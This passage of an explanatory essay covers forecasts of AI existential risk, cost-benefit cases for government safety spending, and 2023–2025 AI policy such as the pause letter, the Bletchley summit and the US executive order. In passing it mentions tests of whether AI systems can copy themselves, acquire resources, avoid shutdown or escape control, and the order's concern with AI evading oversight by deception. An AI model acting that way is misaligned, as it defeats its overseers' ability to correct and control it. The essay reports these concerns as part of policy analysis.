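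Despite these disagreements, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. When they had to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war slightly ahead by the end. They apparently believed that AI was more neglected than nuclear war. A person can therefore reject the high probabilities and still agree with effective altruists about where additional money should go.

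### Why months of argument changed so little

Practical problems are part of the explanation. Participants complained of hasty notes, teams full of anonymous usernames and replies that took over a week. They had to spread their attention over dozens of questions. One recalled answers that rated an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people are freer to look for evidence that confirms what they already think when they forecast the year 2100 than when they forecast next year, because they won't soon be proved wrong. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

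The institute then tried again under better conditions, recruiting 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists suggested the worried participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading and debating over eight weeks, and the median worried participant 31 hours. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

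Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent test of whether an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning its result would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The sceptics started from the belief that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often been fatal to others, as humans were to many large mammals.

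The two groups were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. Several sceptics objected to the label, and one said they considered a 1% risk high.

### What a probability of extinction means

An insurer who gives a house a 1% chance of burning down can check the figure against thousands of similar houses. Humanity has never gone extinct, so a probability of extinction can only describe how strongly someone believes it will happen, given what they know. Some of these beliefs may be better informed than others, but it is very hard to find out which.

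Waiting would not help much. Suppose someone cannot decide between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, and considers each equally likely to be the right estimate. If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, the probability that the experts' figure was right falls only to

0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.9962) = 49.3%.

More than seventy years of survival would be almost no evidence for or against the estimate, and if the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to revise it.

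Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that this slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting contests a bad fit for existential risk. The organisers instead rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates for every risk. This is only weak evidence for the lower estimates, because the superforecasters did better mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to one another.

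Critics who accuse the field of false precision have a good case. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in percentages, the median answer was 5%. When it asked in odds, with different examples, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. An employee of the institute thought, plausibly, that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, but even a small fraction of that effect would matter for estimates of a few percent. In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an effective altruist looked for a trustworthy combined forecast, was not satisfied with any of them, and kept a personal estimate well above the experts' 3%.

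Numerical estimates make it easier to find disagreements. Sandberg's "unlikely" could describe anything from 19% to one in a million, and two people who both used the word might never discover that they disagreed. But the second digit of 0.38% is too precise to take seriously, and calculations that multiply these estimates by trillions of lives, or use them to set a government's budget, carry over all of their uncertainty.

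Forecasters with good records don't all agree either. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, another group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Their estimate includes takeovers in which nobody dies, so it is not directly comparable with the tournament's, but the different definitions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

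### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began to survey a large panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or so. Between May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), depended on how fast the technology improves:

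| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert estimated a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Such a catastrophe would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave more than seven billion people alive, so these are not estimates of extinction.

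People inside the field give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only meeting on existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed the attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10%, and thought that a permanent loss of power might not make the future bad. The organisers had mainly invited people who already worked on these risks, so the results reflect the views of the movement's leaders and their circle, and are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

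### Right about speed, right about extinction?

Forecasters have had more chance to test their views on the speed of AI progress, and most underestimated it. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Language models also did better than either group expected on three standard tests. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, superforecasters had given the actual result a 9.3% chance and experts 21.4%. Across the Olympiad and the three tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

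Forecasts from the institute's newer panel also look cautious. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's predictions fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. In spring 2026 the experts' median prediction was that, by the end of the year, AI could complete software tasks that would take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

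Progress this fast vindicates the people who took AI seriously early, and is a reason to distrust anyone who dismissed the danger because they thought powerful AI was a century away. Many superforecasters had dismissed it on roughly those grounds. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the superforecasters on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, under a narrower definition limited to non-physical work. Their median date, if it happens, was 2047.

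But the survey after the tournament also asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, while the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI progress therefore explains part of their low figure, but correcting it would not raise their estimate to the experts' level, let alone to 25%.

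The people who predicted AI progress best have not shared one view of the risk. On the 38 scored questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between a participant's accuracy and their estimate of any long-term risk.

Rapid progress bears most directly on the first of Carlsmith's steps, whether anyone can build such systems. Raising the probability of that step from 65% to 100% and leaving the others unchanged increases the total from 5% to 8%. Rapid progress may also affect the later steps, because it leaves less time to make the systems safe, and both optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel accepted this. But a score on a mathematics test does not show whether AI systems will seek power or whether people could stop them.

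## The cost-benefit case to governments, 2004 to 2025

Donors can act on Bostrom's argument if it convinces them, but a government spends taxes collected from everybody, including people who see no loss in someone never being born. Advocates who wanted public money therefore needed an argument that these taxpayers could accept. Some turned to cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to compare the money value of a policy's benefits with its costs.

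### Posner's *Catastrophe*

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge who wrote widely on law and economics, applied cost-benefit analysis to risks that could end the world in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He concentrated on asteroids, bioterrorism, abrupt climate change and a hypothetical particle-accelerator accident that would crush the Earth into a ball about 100 metres across. He gave little attention to superintelligent machines because he thought building them would take decades of further scientific work.

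Since nobody knew how likely most of these disasters were, Posner worked backwards from what governments already spent. The magazine Reason reported a lecture in which he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. This was $7 million for each life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, which is about right if the annual probability is

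$2 billion ÷ $1 quadrillion = 1 in 500,000.

Anyone who thinks an attack is more likely than that should want to spend more. Posner called this "inverse cost-benefit analysis". In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), a later article on tsunamis, he added that the annual cost of protection must be compared with the annual expected loss, not with the total loss if the disaster happens.

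The method works best for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate the odds. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book, gives the figures. About $4 million a year went into asteroid work. An asteroid two kilometres wide might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss that Posner priced at $3 quadrillion, so the budget implied odds of about 1 in 750 million a year. The scientific estimate was 1 in 250,000, which is 3,000 times higher. The gap is so large that spending more would make sense even if several of Posner's numbers were badly wrong.

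Posner's collider calculation is much more sensitive to the assumed chance of disaster. He estimated that an American particle collider would bring a net benefit of $400 million. He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance per year that it would destroy the Earth, which added an expected loss of $500 million and made the collider a bad investment. European physicists had put the chance at no more than 1 in 500 million. At that probability, the expected loss is only $10 million and the collider is worth building.

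Parson also objected that inverse cost-benefit analysis leaves out what extra money would achieve. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the disaster. For risks below one in a million, Posner cut the value of a life a hundredfold, to $50,000, for reasons Parson found unpersuasive. The sociologist Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, noted that Posner himself accepted that putting a price on extremely unlikely disasters is essentially arbitrary.

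### Why strong longtermism "overshoots"

Carl Shulman, who had helped introduce Karnofsky to Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, later argued that governments should not base policy on it. He was an adviser to Open Philanthropy when he and Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, published *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024). They say that the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it supports not only more spending on preventing catastrophes but also extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minute reductions in risk.

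On Bostrom's smallest estimate of the future population, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. At $7 million per life, this would imply that a government should be willing to pay roughly $700 trillion for that reduction, several times the world's annual output. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists not to combine future lives with the government's price per life in this way.

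Shulman and Thornley also describe what a strongly longtermist government might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carried even a very small existential risk, and build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Most voters would soon turn against such a government, so they call the policy "democratically unacceptable".

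### The $400 billion sum

They offer an argument that counts only American lives and needs no premise about future generations. It concerns a package of measures that the United States could fund for ten years:

- Against pandemics: better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens.
- Against nuclear war: arms-control diplomacy, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems.
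- Against AI disasters: research on safety and governance.

The listed costs total $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They assume the package would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

To value this, they use the "value of a statistical life". If people will pay an average of $700 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 of them will together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies already use such figures to decide on road safety and pollution rules. The Department of Transportation's range ran from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and Shulman and Thornley take the bottom of it. The sum then goes as follows:

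1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
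4. The calculation assumes that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate that federal guidance prescribes, gives $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by $246 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share is worth $517 billion. So even a taxpayer who cares only about Americans alive today should support the package, provided that it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

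The table reruns the sum with other reductions in risk and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Cut in the decade's risk (percentage points) | American lives saved in expectation | Value of the benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 907,500 | $3.2 trillion | $8.10 |
| 0.1 | 181,500 | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.062 | 112,500 | $400 billion | $1.00 |
| 0.05 | 90,750 | $323 billion | $0.81 |
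| 0.01 | 18,150 | $65 billion | $0.16 |

The case fails if the package has less than about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley think the package reduces the risk by closer to 0.5 percentage points than 0.1. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

### What the package would achieve

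Shulman and Thornley assume the reduction in risk. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and find it plausible. It may be, but nobody could tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance, and at 1 in 10,000 the government would lose 84 cents of every dollar it spent.

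The assumption also depends on how large the risk is to begin with. Using Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the risk of catastrophe at about 17% over the century and 1.85% over the decade, so the package has to remove roughly a twentieth of the decade's risk. If the century's risk were 1%, the decade's would be about 0.1%, and the package would have to eliminate it completely to save 181,500 lives.

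A second argument, which applies only to pandemics, avoids these guesses. The world has had about one pandemic as bad as COVID-19 per century, and economists estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. This is the best-supported part of the case, and pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the $319.6 billion. The argument doesn't support spending on AI, because no AI disaster of that size has happened.

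AI research and governance make up at most $10 billion of the package. On the same assumptions about the value and timing of the benefit, that money is well spent if it cuts the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Most people who take the danger at all seriously would probably accept the spending on those terms. A modest research budget is fairly easy to justify because it costs little, not because there is evidence that the research works.

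A cost-benefit case for government spending may not justify a private donation. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, while bednets save a life for about $5,500. A donor who values everyone alive equally and ignores future generations should therefore prefer bednets to the package as a whole, even if the American government should fund it. Counting future generations could reverse the donor's ranking, but they are deliberately excluded from the calculation for governments.

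### Ord's reply

In long comments on a draft, Toby Ord welcomed the use of cost-benefit analysis but doubted that the case for existing people was as strong as Shulman and Thornley supposed. He argued that a package that only just passes a cost-benefit test on average probably contains parts that fail, and that a government that checked each part would fund only the better ones. He also pointed out that Britain has a fifth of America's population and values each life at about a fifth as much. The same package would therefore bring Britain about a twenty-fifth of the benefit, and even the most favourable American benefit-cost ratio, a little over 20, would fall below 1.

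Thornley replied that the main calculation was deliberately cautious and that several countries could share the cost. Ord agreed that sharing would help, but said international agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when every country would gain. Costing threats separately is also a problem, because society becomes somewhat less willing to pay to remove one major threat after it has removed another, according to research described by the American Economic Association.

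Ord's main objection was to leaving future generations out of the public argument. He denied that appealing to them is undemocratic, arguing that voters elect representatives to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and that people admire leaders who saw a moral truth before the public did, as with the ending of slavery. He also argued that a longtermist can believe that future people count equally and still limit the sacrifices a state may demand of anyone. In his own book, he had suggested that the world raise its spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, to about 0.1% of world output or less, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

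Thornley answered that such arguments are reasonable but offer a finance ministry no way to decide when to stop spending. They give no figure for how much a project must reduce risk per $1 billion to deserve funding. Ord's 1%, for example, is a judgement about what seems proportionate, not the result of a calculation. In the United States it would come to about $280 billion a year, seven times the annual cost of the package.

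Shulman and Thornley still give some weight to the future, by counting what people would pay to protect it. People are willing to pay for things that do not benefit them personally, and American agencies have sometimes counted this. The Justice Department, for example, considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. Longtermists may try to persuade the public to give more. Shulman and Thornley note that in the study that tested Parfit's comparison on the British public, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when people were prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

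Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to promise not to push governments, even in private, to go beyond what citizens are willing to pay for. Otherwise, people may reasonably fear that longtermists with power would sacrifice the present to the future. They add that longtermists would give up little by making this promise, because the best measures against existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later measures achieve less. For example, if safer laboratories and wastewater monitoring would each halve a 1% risk, the first to be adopted would remove 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25. The promise would be hard to check, though, because cost-benefit estimates this flexible can support a wide range of budgets.

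By the end of the exchange, Ord and Thornley held similar views. Thornley accepted that advocates could use arguments about future generations to win support for measures that pass the cost-benefit test. They still disagreed about whether it would be wrong, or merely unrealistic, for a government to go much further.

### How much to spend on AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) with the response to COVID-19. By his figures, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it threatened. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the GDP per person of $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that amount is about 5% of GDP a year, which would be worth spending if it could eliminate the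 risk.

Jones then built a model in which spending cannot eliminate the risk. People divide their income between consumption and safety, and each extra dollar of safety spending achieves less than the one before. In the main version, AI has a one-time 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

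Because every input is uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, typically those in which the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look far too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, but Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP, and the plan removes two-thirds of that risk. The formula seems to compare a single sum, the 0.6, with a share of income that people pay every year. Without that mismatch, the first dollar of safety spending in the main version buys only about 40 cents of benefit, and the best budget is zero.

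A recommended budget of zero is no more reliable as a guide to policy, because it depends on assuming that safety is extraordinarily expensive. In the main version of the model, the first 0.1-percentage-point cut in AI risk costs about $9 trillion, or a third of a year's American GDP. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would buy a cut of that size across AI, pandemics and nuclear war together. Economists can estimate the value of a life from the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs, but they have no comparable way to estimate how much safety spending reduces risk. Until they do, the recommended budget can be almost any amount, depending on the effect assumed.

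Both calculations also leave out what would be lost by slowing AI down. Shulman and Thornley propose paying for research, and Jones assumes that companies will build the technology. A law that delayed AI might also delay new medicines and economic growth. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised growth to 10% a year, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Bostrom's later work on the timing of superintelligence relies on a similar trade-off. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of Jones's 2024 model written for effective altruists, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows for growth that does not depend on AI. Such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, since people give up less by waiting.

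### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Ord had also warned that cost-benefit analysis sways civil servants more than politicians, and that it bores or repels many of the people it would benefit. Advocates who wanted voters to demand action on AI needed a different message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested alternatives on 1,063 Americans in October 2025.

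The survey used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. This forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they might call everything important.

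Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it scored poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger they have never experienced. They acknowledge they have not tested these explanations on messages about AI.

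The method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. It also records what people say would move them, not what they do. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower the average a great deal, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Jobs was the winning theme, but people in focus groups who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a reason for political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

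Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and communications, at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They wanted to find messages that would mobilise the public, and they also worry about extinction. Their professional interest is a reason to want the test repeated independently, although the result was unfavourable to people who had spent years warning about extinction.

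Trippenbach and colleagues propose campaigning on jobs and children in the hope of winning rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies. Starting from a concern that voters share is honest as long as the proposed rules would help with it. Testing chatbots before release could plausibly protect children, but it is much less clear how it would protect anyone's job. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the strategy could stall if politicians passed age limits for chatbots and considered the matter closed.

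## Open letters, summits and laws on AI, 2023 to 2025

The idea that AI could cause human extinction had reached heads of government by 2023, though American voters ranked it last among their concerns about AI in 2025. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause their most advanced work. By November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

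Advocates may have brought some of this about, or they may only have had a message ready when governments decided to act. Four questions help to tell the difference:

- Access: did advocates meet or advise the people who made the decision?
- Agenda: did officials take up the problem because advocates had raised it?
- Wording: did the advocates' terms or definitions enter the official text?
- Outcome: did a government or company do something it would not have done otherwise?

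Access is fairly easy to document. Outcome is much harder, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the advocates.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

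The signatories also made several less famous requests. They wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of very large computing facilities, legal liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. They also asked for watermarks on AI-generated content, which Fortune (2023) explained would help to expose both deepfakes and companies that broke the moratorium.

More than 1,800 people had signed the letter by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and the total eventually reached 31,810. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio. Four researchers whose work the letter cited objected to it. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, pointed out that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". A government can't enforce a moratorium without knowing which models it covers. Officials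 later classified models by the number of calculations used to train them.

It is debatable how far the letter counts as the work of effective altruists. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the Future of Life Institute denies any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who made an unconditional gift in 2021, according to the institute's *Finances*. In 2023 Reuters also described Musk's foundation as a major donor, although the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said Musk had no role in drafting the letter. On the other hand, Open Philanthropy had given the institute money, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the existential-risk centre at Cambridge, has sat on the institute's board from the start. The letter is good evidence of what existential-risk advocates wanted, but weaker evidence of what the effective altruism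 movement wanted.

No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk himself launched an AI company, xAI, within four months. In October 2023 the letter did lead Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, to invite the institute behind it to give a group of senators its views on regulation. In September 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That call has 134,015 signatures. In 2026 employees of AI companies wrote their own, milder letter about slowing down.

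### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories said reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to show how many experts shared it. The statement did not ask for a pause, a law or a new agency, so people who disagreed about every remedy could still sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, though an earlier open letter calling for a pause had been aimed at companies like theirs. Meta's leaders did not sign, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction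 Statement Press Release* (2023), executives from Microsoft and Google did, as did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

Signing required no sacrifice from the companies, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up to reduce the risk. The scientists' signatures are better evidence of real concern. Hinton, for example, had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers.

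This time the link to effective altruism's money is direct. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million to the organisation in November 2022. *Center for AI Safety* (2023), from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, records another $4.0 million in April 2023, the month before the statement. Open Philanthropy (2023) followed in October with an "exit grant" of $1.9 million, intended to cover about a year of operations. The grants were for general support and help explain how the organisation had the staff to gather signatures, though not why Hinton or Altman agreed to sign.

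### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei visited the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in May 2023. Citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised them by asking why they had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came out about a week after the meeting, so either Sunak knew of it in advance or the sources conflated two events. Sunak invited the three to a summit that autumn and got each of them to promise his government access to new models before release.

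Sunak's government had announced the British taskforce that was to test those models in April, before the statement was published. The statement therefore cannot have prompted it, but the pause letter or ChatGPT might have. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had just published an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". In September he reported on the first 11 weeks. When he arrived, the department responsible for AI had one civil servant with experience of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The taskforce had since hired researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under control (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

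Advocates had access through the taskforce. Its partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which tested whether models could copy themselves and survive on their own. Bengio and Paul Christiano, whose research centre ran ARC Evals, sat on its advisory board. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) objected that Christiano had worked for OpenAI until 2021 and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and that the government would not say whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Hogarth wrote that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy.

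The board also included a family doctor and three senior national security officials, one of them the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Two of the partners, a cybersecurity firm and a group that studies how the public can steer technology, came from outside the existential-risk community. Still, a government that wanted to test AI for catastrophic abilities in 2023 could recruit from few places, and effective altruist donors had funded several of those places.

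Sunak (2023) borrowed the advocates' words most clearly on 26 October, when he quoted the extinction statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He told the public not to lose sleep over the danger and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. But "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", he said, the consequences would be extremely serious, and leaders should act when the developers themselves were issuing warnings. This is recognisably the argument about small chances and large stakes, without the appeal to trillions of future people. Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and announced a permanent institute to study AI instead of a law to regulate it.

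The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill credited Sunak with trying to lead but noted complaints that the guest list was narrow and the focus gloomy. US Vice President Kamala Harris, who was in Britain for the event, gave the example of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and asked whether that was not "existential for her".

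*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) includes concerns from both sides of that argument. Its opening paragraphs cover housing, jobs, fairness and bias. The passage on frontier AI warns of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is language from AI safety research, but the declaration does not use the word "extinction". The countries promised to study the risks together and meet again, but accepted no binding duty. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, judged the progress limited but meaningful.

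On the second day, Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. TIME reports that the institute had £100 million, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, and had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before release. Its staff checked whether models could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or escape their makers' control.

The institute had no power to compel anyone. Early on, British officials asked AI companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They settled for testing through a chat interface, and the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests. The institute often doesn't publish its results or disclose whether a company acted on them. Britain would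 probably not have built the ability to test frontier AI so early without the advocates, but outsiders can rarely tell whether the tests made any model safer.

Two other British proposals lasted. Sunak had suggested an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. According to UK AISI, Bengio went on to chair a review of AI safety science that drew on experts from 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their models. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) notes that many of them have since submitted reports on their practices. The commitments were voluntary, but they got companies to write down their safety plans, which American states later required by law.

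### The American executive order

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to report when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, share the results of their safety tests, and explain how they protected the model's weights from theft.

For scale, suppose that a company has 10,000 chips and each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, reaching the threshold takes

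10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the order covered no model known at the time. It set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a small model of that kind might still help someone to design a pathogen.

Officials based the thresholds on computing power because a company knows how much it is using before training ends, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, models below a fixed threshold become as capable as those that once exceeded it.

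The order's definitions included some of the advocates' concerns, listing the evasion of "human control or oversight" by deception as a dangerous ability alongside help with weapons and cyberattacks. But the order as a whole was much broader. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that its idea of safety ranged from civil rights and disruption at work to biosecurity and foreign access to AI. A year earlier, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had mostly used "safe" to mean that a system in ordinary use would not cause unintended harm or discriminate. Wang describes safety as a "boundary object", a term that lets groups work together without agreeing on what it means.

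Advocates therefore contributed part of the order but did not set its theme. They had access through RAND, a research organisation that had received money from Open Philanthropy. According to The Daily Beast, RAND heavily shaped the text. The order also led to an American AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before release.

### The European Union's rules for the largest models

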